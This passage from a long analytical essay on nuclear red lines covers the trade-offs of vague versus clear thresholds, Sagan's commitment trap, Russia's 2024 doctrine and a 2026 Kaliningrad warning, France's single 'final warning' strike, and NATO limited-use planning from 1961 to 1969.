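Altman's data also count against keeping lines vague. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. He argues that grey areas make a grab more likely because they make it less likely to provoke a war. The two-thirds figure alone doesn't show how dangerous a grey area is, since that depends on how many borders have one. The cases are also mostly minor. War on the Rocks describes most of them as seizures of small islands, quarrels over rugged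 and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration of mountains. A government might be more careful around a line if it thought that crossing it could trigger nuclear use.

Altman does not think clear declarations are enough either. He often prefers tripwires, small forces stationed where an attacker would have to fight them, as Western troops were in West Berlin. A tripwire marks the line on the ground, and an attacker who kills the soldiers there knows that their government has noticed. But placing a tripwire can itself be provocative.

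The argument for a vague threshold is that an opponent who doesn't know exactly where it is has to stay further away from it. William Cohen, the American defence secretary, said in 1998 that ambiguity about nuclear weapons helped security by leaving adversaries unsure how the United States would respond to a chemical or biological attack. France does not define its vital interests exactly, for similar reasons. Perkovich adds that leaders may be vague to keep their freedom of action, or because they have not decided what they would do.

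A simple model gives an idea of the trade-off. Suppose an opponent can seize up to 100 kilometres of ground and values each kilometre at 1. If he crosses the defender's line, the defender responds, and he loses the ground and another 40 besides. If he knows that the line is at 50 kilometres, he stops just short of it and the defender never has to respond. Now suppose he knows only that the line lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every point equally likely. An advance of *x* kilometres is then worth, on average,

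*x* × (1 − *x*/100) − 40 × *x*/100,

which is highest when *x* is 30. Vagueness has saved the defender about 20 kilometres, but there is now a 30 per cent chance that the opponent crosses the line. If the response is a trade sanction, the defender may think this a good bargain. If it is a nuclear explosion, 20 kilometres is a poor return for a 30 per cent chance of having to set one off.

The model also assumes that the opponent is sure there is a line. If he suspects there is none, every kilometre he takes safely will strengthen his suspicion, and he will go further.

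A threat can also lose clarity when a state attaches it to several acts. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, for destroying Kuwait's oil fields or for terrorism against the coalition. Iraq set fire to the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks, but did not use its chemical or biological weapons. Sagan therefore doubts the popular view that the letter is a clear case of successful nuclear deterrence. Iraqi officials later said that it had deterred them, but they had reason to say so, because sparing the Iraqi people a nuclear attack sounded better than fearing for the regime, which the Americans had also threatened to remove.

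### The commitment trap

A declared threshold can also constrain the state that declares it, an effect Sagan called the commitment trap. If an opponent crosses the line despite a nuclear threat, the leader who made the threat may feel compelled to carry it out to protect his own reputation and his country's, even if he would otherwise have chosen a different response.

Sagan argues that an opponent judges a threat by the interests the state has at stake, the counter-retaliation it would suffer, its leader's general toughness, and whether other countries would accept the act as legitimate. The opponent can estimate all of these beforehand, and talk in a crisis should not change the estimates, because every leader has an incentive to exaggerate. A new threat adds only what Fearon called audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers by backing down. It therefore deters only to the extent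 that it binds the leader to act, so any extra deterrence comes with extra risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that without a nuclear threat the chance of a chemical attack is 10 per cent, and the chance that the president would answer it with nuclear weapons is 5 per cent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If a threat cuts the chance of an attack to 4 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear answer to 40 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use rises to 1.6 per cent, more than three times as high. Sagan concluded that the United States should threaten a devastating conventional response instead.

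His main historical evidence is Kennedy's behaviour over Cuba. The public warnings of September 1962 had been fairly vague, but Kennedy felt bound by them once the missiles were in Cuba. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. In this case, a vague threat pushed a president towards military action, though not towards using nuclear weapons.

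The 1991 Gulf War suggests the opposite. In December 1990, Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, but he stayed vague in public. His hints evidently did not bind him, although Iraq never tested this. Sagan also saw a danger in the memoirs that revealed the decision. A later president might feel he had to make a nuclear threat more explicit so that opponents would not think he was bluffing as Bush had.

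The political scientists Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf tested for the commitment trap among the American public. They recruited 1,001 adults online and gave them a story in which North Korea is about to use chemical weapons, and a social media post by a fictional President Smith. One group read only that the government had intelligence of the coming attack. Another also read a vague threat of an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response, with all military options under consideration. The third group read that the United States would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

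In the story, North Korea then attacks Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The researchers told some randomly chosen participants that Smith responded with nuclear weapons, and told the others that he used only non-nuclear force. All participants rated his handling of the crisis on a seven-point scale.

Smith did not lose approval when he hinted at nuclear weapons and then held back, although he should have if the trap works through public opinion. Among the 476 people in the analysis who read of a non-nuclear response, those who had seen the vague threat approved of Smith about as much as those who had seen no threat. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 63% of the time (*p* = 0.627). Approval of the non-nuclear response was clearly lower after the explicit nuclear threat than after the vague one (*p* < 0.001).

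But even when President Smith had made the vague threat, participants approved of him less if he used nuclear weapons than if he held back (*p* < 0.001). Neither kind of threat made participants more likely to want a nuclear strike.

To check whether participants had missed the nuclear hint in the vague threat, the researchers asked another 151 people how likely they thought various responses were. These people rated nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.497). The researchers took this to mean that people understood the hint, although a sample of 151 could easily miss a moderate difference.

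Smith always retaliated in some way, whereas Kennedy had worried about doing nothing. The political scientist Susan Martin had made a similar distinction in reply to Sagan, arguing that a state damages its reputation by failing to punish, not by choosing a different means of punishment. This suggests that a leader has some room to answer a crossed threshold with a small act. His public may accept almost any serious response if he has promised only "a response", but a conventional strike may look like a retreat if he has promised a nuclear warning shot. However, an opponent has less reason to believe a threat that a leader can drop so easily.

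The experiment does not cover allies, adversaries, or what leaders believe. Leaders might feel trapped even if voters would forgive them. Public opinion does seem to matter to leaders, though. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which public support made British members of parliament, and American and British officials, more willing to endorse nuclear first use.

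### Russia's 2024 doctrine

Russia's current doctrine combines precise thresholds with very loose ones. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible:

- reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies;
- an adversary's use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against their territory, or against Russian forces or facilities abroad;
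- action against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response;
- conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates "a critical threat to their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity";
- reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have set out in a massive attack and are crossing the Russian border.

The use of weapons of mass destruction is the clearest of these. The two conditions that depend on "reliable data" cannot be met until Russia has detected something, but a false alarm that Russian commanders found reliable would presumably meet them too. The document gives no number for a massive attack and does not list the critical infrastructure, as such a list would in effect be a list of targets. An attacker could therefore disable a radar or a command post without knowing that it had crossed a nuclear threshold.

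The condition on conventional aggression is the loosest. The Belfer Center notes that the 2020 version required that "the very existence of the state" be in jeopardy. On a plain reading, the new wording sets a lower threshold, though the Russian International Affairs Council suggests that it probably just explains what the older phrase meant. Under either reading, an opponent has no test to apply, because the loss of a single village violates a country's territorial integrity and only the Russian president decides whether the threat is critical.

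The doctrine handles attribution by decree, much as Kennedy did in 1962. It treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance, and an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. This makes it easy for Russia to say who crossed the threshold, but Russia may then blame a government for a strike that it neither ordered nor knew about. The doctrine also makes it a principle to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of a possible nuclear response.

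### The Kaliningrad warning

In September 2026 Russia announced a threshold specific to Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised enclave between two NATO members, Poland and Lithuania. NATO had held an air exercise in the region in mid-August. Military sources said the exercise was meant to show that the alliance could control the enclave if Russia attacked an ally, according to the Romanian report *Rusia a avertizat NATO că poate folosi inclusiv arme nucleare*, from Știrile ProTV. NATO took the Russian warning mainly as a response to that exercise.

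Russia issued the warning in a written note to NATO and in public statements by several of its embassies. The Korea Times' *Russia sends nuclear warning to NATO as tensions rise in the Baltic* quotes the note from a Reuters dispatch. In it, Russia accused NATO of a "dangerous and reckless course" that could lead to direct armed conflict. Russia said it would be ready to use its entire arsenal, "including nuclear weapons", if NATO countries made any attempt to isolate Kaliningrad from the rest of Russia, and that it might strike decision-making centres in member states from the start of a conflict. ABC News' *Russia warns NATO of a possible nuclear response* (2026) reports that the embassies claimed to have information that NATO was preparing an air and naval blockade.

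NATO replied in writing that none of its exercises or activities threatened Russian territory. It called on Russia to end the invasion of Ukraine, to stop behaving recklessly towards the allies and to "cease its irresponsible nuclear rhetoric". Mark Rutte, the secretary general, said there was no real risk of nuclear weapons being used against the Baltic states. He said he did not take the threat that seriously because Vladimir Putin knew he could never win against NATO. One NATO diplomat called the note just another attempt at intimidation, but a senior European defence official said that Russia had not threatened the alliance like this since the Cold War.

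As written, this threshold is clearer than "a critical threat" because it names a place, and a full blockade would be easy to see and attribute. But the phrase "any attempt" makes a crossing hard to verify. Inspecting a few ships might be the first step of a blockade or ordinary policing, depending on intentions that Russia can't observe. Russia and NATO already disagreed about the facts. Russian embassies said NATO was preparing a blockade, and NATO denied having any designs on Kaliningrad.

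An opponent can also cross a declared line in good faith if the two sides disagree about whether an act, such as a blockade, counts as war. Nikolai Sokov, a nuclear analyst and former Russian diplomat, told Reuters that Russia expected further Western action, possibly including a blockade of the Baltic. He thought Europeans would see this as just below the level of war, while Russia would see it as open war.

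The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russian diplomats were only reminding "hotheads in Europe" of existing policy documents. The doctrine lists the isolation of Russian territory, including the blocking of vital transport routes, among the military risks that deterrence is meant to counter, but not among the five conditions for nuclear use. A blockade would meet one of those conditions only if Russia treated it as armed aggression that critically threatened its territorial integrity. The note therefore either added a threshold or revealed how Moscow interprets an existing one, and NATO planners could not have told which from the published text.

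### When crossings go unanswered

Two months later Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, wrote that Ukraine and Western countries had already "formally" created situations in which Russia might consider a nuclear strike in a number of cases, which he did not specify. TASS's *NATO, Ukraine creating threats to nuclear security, NPT* summarised his article for the Moscow Journal of International Law on 23 November 2026. Medvedev wrote that Russia's president also weighs all other factors and whether a response would be proportionate to the harm, and that events had not so far made nuclear use immediately necessary.

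Medvedev nevertheless insisted that if the scenarios in the doctrine occurred, the president would be "not only entitled but also obligated" to use nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that such situations had already arisen without a strike. It also goes beyond the doctrine, in which Russia only "reserves the right" to use them. The extracts in Коммерсантъ's *Это должны в полной мере осознать все, кто сегодня играет с огнем* include his remark that the doctrine largely serves to signal to an adversary the likely consequences of crossing red lines. But an adversary who reads that he has already crossed some of these lines without suffering those consequences may well conclude that they would be milder than Russia claims.

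Medvedev doesn't decide on nuclear use, and Russia's ambassador in London has described his comments as private opinions. But other Russians have also worried that the threats aren't taken seriously. Realitatea's *Kremlinul s-a sucit* relays a Washington Post report from September 2024 in which a Russian official said the nuclear threats had become more numerous but no longer frightened anyone. The analyst Konstantin Blokhin, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, complains in Поглед.инфо's *Дмитрий Медведев формулира правно задължение за ядрен отговор*, a Bulgarian commentary, that the West doubts Moscow's political will. The commentary traces Western aid from anti-tank missiles to tanks, long-range missiles and F-16 aircraft, with Russia warning at each step. Russia sometimes responded, as with the Oreshnik launch in November 2024, but never with a nuclear weapon.

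The warning shot example suggests how quickly credibility might wear away. In that example, the opponent stopped because a prompt warning raised his estimate of the probability that the defender was resolved from 15 to 41 per cent, well above the 20 per cent needed to stop him. If the defender lets one crossing pass and answers the second, the estimate only gets back to 15 per cent. If it lets two pass and answers the third, the estimate only gets back to 4 per cent. Both are below 20 per cent, so the opponent ignores the delayed warning.

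This calculation assumes that resolve is a fixed trait that a state carries from one crisis to the next. Scholars disagree about that. Schelling thought a country's commitments were interdependent, so that giving way in one place would make opponents doubt its word elsewhere. General Maxwell Taylor likewise told Kennedy in October 1962 that if the United States did not respond in Cuba, it would lose its credibility in Berlin and everywhere else. According to Cebul, most scholars of coercion still think a threat is credible because of a state's power and its reputation for resolve.

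Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press are the best-known sceptics. Mercer argued that governments tend to attribute a rival's retreat to circumstances, so a state that backs down does not easily earn a reputation for weakness. Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the present balance of power and the interests at stake, and pay little attention to what the other side did last time. If he is right, the estimate in the example returns to 15 per cent in every new crisis. As Sagan observes, scholars on both sides agree that leaders behave as if reputation matters, which is enough to create a commitment trap even if the leaders are mistaken.

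The American record suggests that power and reputation are not sufficient. Cebul cites a study of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy that found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. States also change their minds about what they will accept, which the former British ambassador Nigel Gould-Davies uses as an argument against the idea of fixed red lines. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a large chemical attack the following year, he did not strike, and settled for an agreement under which Syria would give up its stockpile. His successor did strike Syria over chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018, so it would have been wrong to infer from 2013 that the United States would never strike.

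Even on the sceptics' view, an opponent may learn something from a long series of crossings in one war, since they show how much the state that set the threshold cares about that dispute, but he learns less about how much it cares about a different one. Western governments have sent Ukraine one weapon after another that Russia had warned them not to send, and have learned a good deal about what Russia will tolerate there. 24 Канал's *Медведєв знову погрожує ядерним ударом* cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, as saying that Ukraine's long campaign of strikes inside Russia has not made Russian nuclear use more likely. But no NATO country has yet tried to cut off Kaliningrad. A government that expected Russia to tolerate this because it had tolerated the tanks and the missiles would be relying on the kind of inference that Press thinks leaders seldom make in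 a crisis. Rutte gave a different reason for his calm, saying that Russia could not win.

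## France's single final warning

France has never told its opponents exactly where its nuclear threshold lies, but it has announced that if they cross it, the president may order a single nuclear strike to show them that the war has changed in nature and give them a last chance to stop. The French call this strike the *ultime avertissement*, or final warning. It will not be repeated, and an aggressor who carries on faces strategic strikes on his own country. This is the clearest case of a limited signalling response that a state has announced in advance.

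In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany on 2 March 2026, Macron called the warning "single and non-renewable" (Macron 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). Earlier presidents had said much the same, but the strike that would deliver it has changed a good deal since French planners first thought of using it against Soviet tanks.

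### From a salvo to a single strike

The idea of a final warning predates the term. *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l'atome*, an article on the French military website Theatrum Belli, traces the idea to General Charles Ailleret, head of the French armed forces in the 1960s. Ailleret wanted to answer a Soviet invasion at once with nuclear weapons against the invading armies and their rear areas, but he was willing to hold off bombing the Soviet Union itself.

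At that time French forces in West Germany relied on Honest John, an American artillery rocket with a range of about 50 kilometres, and the United States kept custody of the nuclear warheads. The Americans removed the warheads in 1966, when President de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's integrated command. France then built its own missile, Pluton, and formed its first Pluton regiment in 1975. Theatrum Belli's *Le nucléaire dans l’armée de Terre* explains that NATO commanders would have used Honest John to halt a Soviet breakthrough, whereas the French president would have used Pluton to send a message. Some French officers took years to accept the difference.

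The government stated this policy openly in September 1981. *Address given by French Prime Minister Pierre Mauroy on a coherent defence* (Mauroy, 1981) confirmed the strategic choices of earlier governments. *Les mutations du concept d'ultime avertissement* (Baconnet, 2016) quotes a passage in which Mauroy said that the purpose of tactical nuclear weapons was to restore deterrence at the strategic level, not to win a battle. Using them would show that the president was determined to go to extremes if he had to, including strikes on the enemy's population.

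Later that month General Lacaze, the chief of the defence staff, used the term "final warning" in a lecture. He said that the warning needed a military effect and so had to be "effective and brutal", which meant a "relatively massive" use of tactical weapons, limited in time and space. It might come at the start of the war or after some conventional fighting. Lacaze expressly ruled out a warning shot and a graduated response of the kind NATO had adopted. A shot that hurt nobody could have looked timid, and the tank columns it left intact might have reached the French border before Moscow decided how to respond.

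Baconnet describes the Cold War plan as one salvo against a large number of targets, and Theatrum Belli also describes it as massive, single and not repeated. The "once only" rule therefore goes back to the Cold War, but the size of the strike later changed.

In 1984 the government formally adopted the final warning and renamed its tactical weapons "prestrategic". President Mitterrand wanted to make clear that he would decide whether to use them based on France's vital interests, whatever the state of the battle.

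When the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the salvo lost its targets. The army put Hadès, Pluton's successor, into storage as soon as it arrived, and France dismantled the force in 1997. But presidents kept the warning. In 2001 Jacques Chirac avoided the word "warning" but said France could show an adversary that French vital interests were at stake and that France was determined to protect them. In 2006 he said that France did not have to choose between inaction and annihilation against a regional power, and that it had reduced the number of warheads on some submarine missiles with this in mind. François Hollande said in 2015 that an adversary might misjudge the limits of France's vital interests, and that France could then show its resolve with a nuclear warning meant to restore deterrence. Macron kept the single warning strike in his first nuclear speech, in 2020, according to *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented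 towards Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW.

None of these statements repeats Lacaze's demand for a brutal military effect. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a defence ministry brochure of June 2026, describes the warning as optional, strategic by nature and never a means of gaining the military upper hand. The warning has evidently shrunk, but no president has said by how much. A "single" warning could still involve several weapons, as the Cold War salvo would have. Baconnet thought Hollande had updated the concept and perhaps distorted it.

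### What the strike would tell each side

General Lucien Poirier supplied much of the theory. Le Rubicon, a French journal of strategy, counts him among the fathers of French nuclear doctrine for his work at a government research centre in the 1960s. The doctrine was that a weak state could deter a strong one. France could not match the Soviet arsenal, but it could threaten to do more damage than conquering France was worth. Under this doctrine alone, a president who saw Soviet tanks in Bavaria would not know whether they were coming for France, and he could only wait or order strikes on Soviet cities, which would bring strikes on French ones.

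Poirier wanted the president to be able to test the enemy's intentions first. The test would begin with a conventional battle between the invader and France's First Army and tactical air force, which had some 220,000 men, 1,500 tanks and 450 combat aircraft. The French forces did not have to win. An opponent who was only probing would be unlikely to fight through a force that size, so the battle would gain time and show how serious he was. If he kept advancing, the nuclear strike would follow. Poirier described the role of tactical nuclear weapons as *éclairage*, French soldiers' word for scouting ahead.

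The strike is a costly signal to the aggressor that France is willing to cross the nuclear threshold. Poirier added that the defender also learns from it. Until the strike, the aggressor can claim that his aims are limited. If he keeps advancing after it, he shows that he accepts the risk of strategic retaliation. As Baconnet summarises the argument, France no longer doubts that the aggressor means to attack its vital interests, and the aggressor learns that he can no longer create doubt by stalling.

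Some invented figures show how much the president might learn. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the invader has limited aims and that he means to conquer France. After a warning, an invader with limited aims halts nine times out of ten, and a would-be conqueror three times out of ten. If the invasion continues, the probability that France faces a conqueror is

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88.

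The test works only if the opponent is able to stop. If broken communications or confusion keep four in ten invaders with limited aims moving, the probability falls to about 0.64, which is weak evidence for ordering the destruction of cities. A massive salvo against an army in the field is likely to cause such confusion. Poirier's own reasoning therefore gives some support to the smaller strike of later years.

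Poirier thought the choice between all and nothing remained. The warning postpones it and gives the president better information when he has to make it.

### Vital interests and the president's decision

An attack on France's vital interests could trigger the warning. Macron said that France had deliberately never defined these interests precisely. He said they include its territory in Europe and overseas but extend beyond the national borders, and asked whether anyone could imagine a threat to the survival of France's closest partners that did not affect its own vital interests. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, notes that earlier presidents had not mentioned the overseas territories. She connects the addition with Chinese threats to places such as New Caledonia and with the challenge to Danish sovereignty over Greenland.

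France's warning strike is also its response to an opponent who crosses this vague threshold without knowing it. Hollande gave an adversary's possible mistake as the reason for having the warning, and the Ministère des Armées likewise describes the target as a state that has misjudged the nature of France's vital interests. With the strike, France would show both its resolve and where the threshold was, though only after the opponent had crossed it. An opponent who crossed by mistake is probably the one most likely to turn back. But a clearer statement of the threshold might have prevented the misunderstanding, and a nuclear explosion is a terrible way to correct it.

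Only the president can give the order, and no ally has a vote in the decision. Lacaze said in 1981 that the warning could not be left to the military command, because it was part of the political handling of the whole crisis. The Ministère des Armées bases the president's power on his direct election by the people. The prime minister is responsible for ensuring that the weapons are intact, that the forces use them only as the president has directed, and that the president can always order their use.

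This makes authorisation simple, and the opponent knows whose resolve he has to estimate. But the warning's credibility then depends on one person, so an opponent has to reassess it with each new president.

### Possible weapons and targets

France would most likely use Rafale fighters to deliver the warning. The air force has two squadrons that can carry the ASMPA-R, a supersonic nuclear missile, and the navy can fly Rafales with the same missile from the carrier *Charles de Gaulle* if the president activates that force. Aircraft suit a warning because the opponent can watch them getting ready. France rejects a graduated series of nuclear strikes, but it can escalate its preparations in several stages. The Ministère des Armées lists these as reserving the aircraft for the nuclear mission, moving them to nuclear bases, sending out the carrier, fitting the missiles, perhaps redeploying, and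 taking off. Until the president gives the final order, the aircraft can turn back.

A submarine could also fire the warning. Baconnet reads Chirac's remark about fewer warheads on some missiles as a possible hint that a submarine could launch a missile with a single low-yield warhead. He thinks this would be a last resort. Radar could trace the missile's path back to the submarine, and if France had no other submarine at sea, the launch would expose the force it was using to threaten the opponent. The opponent might also mistake a submarine-launched missile for the first of many.

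Baconnet suggests a yield of a few kilotons or less than one, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. He also considers a weapon used mainly for its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. These are his inferences. He calls the reduction in yield "supposed" and is unsure whether France can adjust the power of its submarine warheads.

A small yield would limit deaths and make the strike easier to tell from a general attack. An electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion might kill few people directly, but it is harder to confine and could reach neighbouring countries. It could also disable the radars and radios that the opponent needs to understand what has happened and to halt his forces. If he lost his early-warning network, he might well conclude that a larger attack was coming.

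The French government does not specify the target of a warning strike. During the Cold War, the target was the invading army, which would probably have been on German soil. Theatrum Belli recalls that the Germans had the strongest reservations about the prestrategic weapons because they feared that part of their country would become a field of radioactive ruins. A strike today might fall on an airfield, a ship, a remote military site or an empty area. The Ministère des Armées says only that France could carry out the strike "against" the aggressor, which sounds more like selective use than demonstrative use but is not conclusive.

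### Why there would be no second warning

François Géré, a French strategist whom Baconnet consulted, insists that the final warning was never a rung on a NATO-style escalation ladder, on which an opponent can answer each step with a slightly higher one. Such an opponent may tolerate one small strike because he expects the next to be small too. France would do badly in that contest. In 2008 it cut its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads, a small fraction of Russia's, and it does not try to match other nuclear powers. By ruling out a second warning, France hopes to eliminate the intermediate steps, so that the opponent has to weigh stopping against a strike from which, in Macron's words, no state would recover, however vast.

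This is the same trade-off as in massive retaliation: a bigger threat can deter even if the opponent thinks it less likely to be carried out, but he may also find it less believable. Suppose again that the opponent gains 10 by continuing unpunished. The threat of a second limited strike, from which he would lose 20, deters him only if he thinks the strike is more than 33 per cent likely. For a strategic strike, from which he would lose 1,000, a probability of 1 per cent is enough.

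But if he thought a second limited strike 50 per cent likely and a strategic one only 0.5 per cent likely, the ladder would stop him and the French plan would not. The plan depends on the first explosion persuading him that a president willing to order it might also order a strategic strike.

The warning could also fail for technical reasons. If the missile malfunctions or the opponent's defences shoot it down, the president must either send another, which would look like a second warning, or move on to strategic strikes. French forces regularly fire these missiles without nuclear warheads to prove that they work. A president could also send several at once, but the strike would look larger on the opponent's radar.

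### What Macron changed in 2026

Macron kept the warning, the vagueness about vital interests and the president's sole authority to decide on nuclear use. He again rejected tactical use and any graduated nuclear response. His main innovation was "forward deterrence", under which European allies may take part in nuclear exercises, support French operations with conventional forces, and temporarily host French strategic aircraft. He named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners, and by June the Ministère des Armées had added Norway.

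He refused to give these countries a guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. Fayet therefore denies that this is a French "nuclear umbrella", and she corrects newspapers that reported a plan to station French nuclear weapons abroad. France might send a Rafale carrying a nuclear weapon to an ally in a crisis, but it would not store weapons there.

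Forward deterrence gives the president more ways to signal before he reaches the final warning. Landing Rafales in Poland, for example, sends a different message from keeping them in eastern France. But forward deterrence also makes the limits of France's vital interests harder to judge. Olivier Zajec, a professor of strategy, told French deputies that some partners see the speech as a first step towards extending those interests to all of Europe, which he considers a misreading (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). If friendly governments can misread the speech, an adversary can too, and could think France's vital interests are broader or narrower than they are.

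Macron also ordered more warheads, the first increase since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. He justified the increase by saying that adversaries are improving their defences and might act together. He did not say how many warheads would be added, and said that France would stop publishing figures on its arsenal. More warheads make the strategic strike threatened by the warning more likely to get through, but they do little to persuade an opponent that a president would order it.

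Experts disagree about how much his omissions mean. He dropped the phrase "unacceptable damage" and also "strict sufficiency", the principle of keeping the arsenal as small as its task allowed. Unlike most presidential speeches since 2001, his did not say that France would aim at an enemy's "centres of power". Fayet thinks this omission may point to a wider range of targets. Emmanuelle Maitre, a researcher who testified alongside Zajec at the Assemblée nationale, argued that the new wording on damage leaves the substance of the doctrine unchanged and that the principle behind strict sufficiency survives.

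The part of the speech closest to Poirier's thinking concerned conventional forces. Macron wants Europeans to build early-warning systems, air defences and long-range missiles so that they can manage a war below the nuclear threshold. In 2020 he had said that strong conventional forces can test an adversary's determination early by forcing him to reveal his real intentions. Poirier gave the First Army that job. France and its partners are far from having all the means to do it, and Fayet finds that the European projects for early warning and long-range strike have so far produced nothing concrete. Until they do, a president may have to decide on a nuclear warning knowing less about the aggressor than Poirier thought necessary.

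### First use and a promise nobody can verify

The simplest objection is that the warning would be the first use of nuclear weapons in a war, after deterrence has failed. In an article for Pressenza, Marc Finaud of the French disarmament group IDN contrasts the warning with Macron's claim that the arsenal is "strictly defensive". France does not really dispute that this would be first use. Macron spoke of the "deliberate crossing of the nuclear threshold", a responsibility that France would bear alone.

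France replies that "defensive" describes the cause it would fight for, regardless of who uses a nuclear weapon first. The Ministère des Armées says that France would use one only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, and never for conquest, aggression, coercion or to consolidate a military advantage. This position is consistent, except perhaps on coercion. The stated purpose of the warning is to make an aggressor give up what he is already doing, which Schelling calls compellence.

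One objection is that deterrence has already failed by the time France gives the warning. The French answer that it has failed only once, and that the warning may restore it before the far worse strikes that would otherwise follow. This is a reasonable argument for having the option, but no French text offers evidence that the warning would work. Calling the warning "optional" helps, because a president who thinks it would fail need not give one, and an opponent who sees no warning cannot be quite so sure that the president has lost his nerve.

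An opponent also cannot verify France's promise not to repeat the strike. France would still have other missiles and aircraft after the first shot. If the warning failed and the invasion continued, the president could order strategic strikes and expect the destruction of his own country, or do nothing and perhaps lose the war. A second small strike would look very attractive to him, whatever he and his predecessors had said. If the opponent foresees this, he will expect another limited strike, and with it the gradual escalation that France meant to rule out.

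French officials do not answer this objection directly, but their doctrine suggests a partial reply. France gave up its land-based nuclear missiles, it has no concept for using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and presidents of different parties have stood by the single warning for decades. A president also has a good reason not to fire a second time, since doing so would show the opponent that he did not dare to use his strategic forces. These facts make the promise more plausible, but a president could still drop it in his next speech, because the latest presidential speech is, according to the Ministère des Armées, the only authority on French nuclear doctrine.

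## Demonstrative and selective nuclear use in NATO and American planning

A French president can order the final warning alone, but NATO had to plan its limited nuclear response for up to fifteen governments. Most of them had no nuclear weapons, and some expected the war to destroy their countries. They argued for 25 years over the purpose of a first nuclear explosion, where it should take place and how much say each government would have.

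### The Berlin plans of 1961

Schelling's paper on nuclear bargaining reached Kennedy in the summer of 1961, and by October a similar idea was in official plans. The Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin, and on 17 October NATO's governing council agreed on instructions to the alliance's commanders, subject to approval by governments. The instructions, *NATO Planning for Berlin Emergency* (Stikker, 1961), required commanders to prepare a catalogue of plans from which governments could choose. The aim was to put growing pressure on Moscow while giving it as many chances as possible to pause and reconsider.

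The instructions allowed planned nuclear use in three circumstances: if the enemy used nuclear weapons first, if NATO was about to lose a major operation, or if governments took "a specific political decision" to use the weapons selectively, to demonstrate that the alliance was willing and able to do so. A commander could report a nuclear attack or a looming defeat, but the instructions did not define what would prompt the political decision. This left governments free to choose, and Moscow would have had to guess how far it could go before they called for a demonstration.

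National Security Action Memorandum 109, which Kennedy approved the same month, set out the American plan in four stages. It began with probes on the access routes by a platoon or less. If the obstruction continued, the allies would reinforce and apply economic and maritime pressure, and then turn to larger non-nuclear operations, such as a naval blockade or an advance into East Germany by a division or more. The fourth stage was nuclear and had three steps: selective attacks mainly to demonstrate the will to use nuclear weapons, limited tactical use to gain a military advantage as well, and general nuclear war.

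The allies could start with any of these, but they had to be ready to go on to general war. The memorandum also conceded that they would only partly control events, because the Soviet Union might answer a limited attack in kind or with an unrestrained one. A West German reading the list would have noticed how few steps it had, though an American planner could take some comfort from knowing the next step if the signal failed.

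### The 1969 guidelines

The flexible response strategy that NATO adopted in December 1967 included demonstrative use and selective strikes among its possible steps, but gave little guidance on choosing between them. The Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of defence ministers that first met in April 1967, became responsible for developing that guidance. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017) describes how the allies had turned to consultation on nuclear policy after years of debate about sharing ownership and control of the weapons.

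A year later the American defence secretary, Clark Clifford, told the group that his outstanding impression of the subject was uncertainty. The historian Schmid, in *Nukleares Skalpell oder Damoklesschwert?*, quotes the records of the meeting. Clifford asked whether NATO's 7,000 tactical nuclear weapons in Europe could make up for a shortage of soldiers if both sides used such weapons, and whether anyone could keep a nuclear war local when each side would have a reason to destroy the other's weapons first. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted something like a handbook of cases for nuclear use. Denis Healey thought a "nuclear 'Rule Book'" would be a mistake, but he wanted ministers to decide on an intermediate response, because recent exercises had shown that an alliance facing conventional defeat could not credibly threaten to go straight to strategic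 weapons.

Healey worked out guidelines with his West German counterpart. In March 1969 he told the British parliament that they concerned the tactical use of nuclear weapons within a strategy of deterrence "by posing the threat of escalation" (Hansard, 1969). The Nuclear Planning Group approved them that November as the Provisional Political Guidelines, and defence ministers adopted them in December, along with a second paper on consultation (Hansard, *NATO Forces and Nuclear Weapons*).

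The guidelines, numbered DPC/D(69)58, dealt with the case in which NATO uses nuclear weapons before the enemy does. Fakti's *A declassified NATO document from 1969 reveals plans for a first nuclear* (2025), a Bulgarian report, gives a summary that comes from TASS. The main purpose of first use was to make the enemy stop by showing that the alliance was determined to escalate. The possible first steps included

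- demonstrative use;
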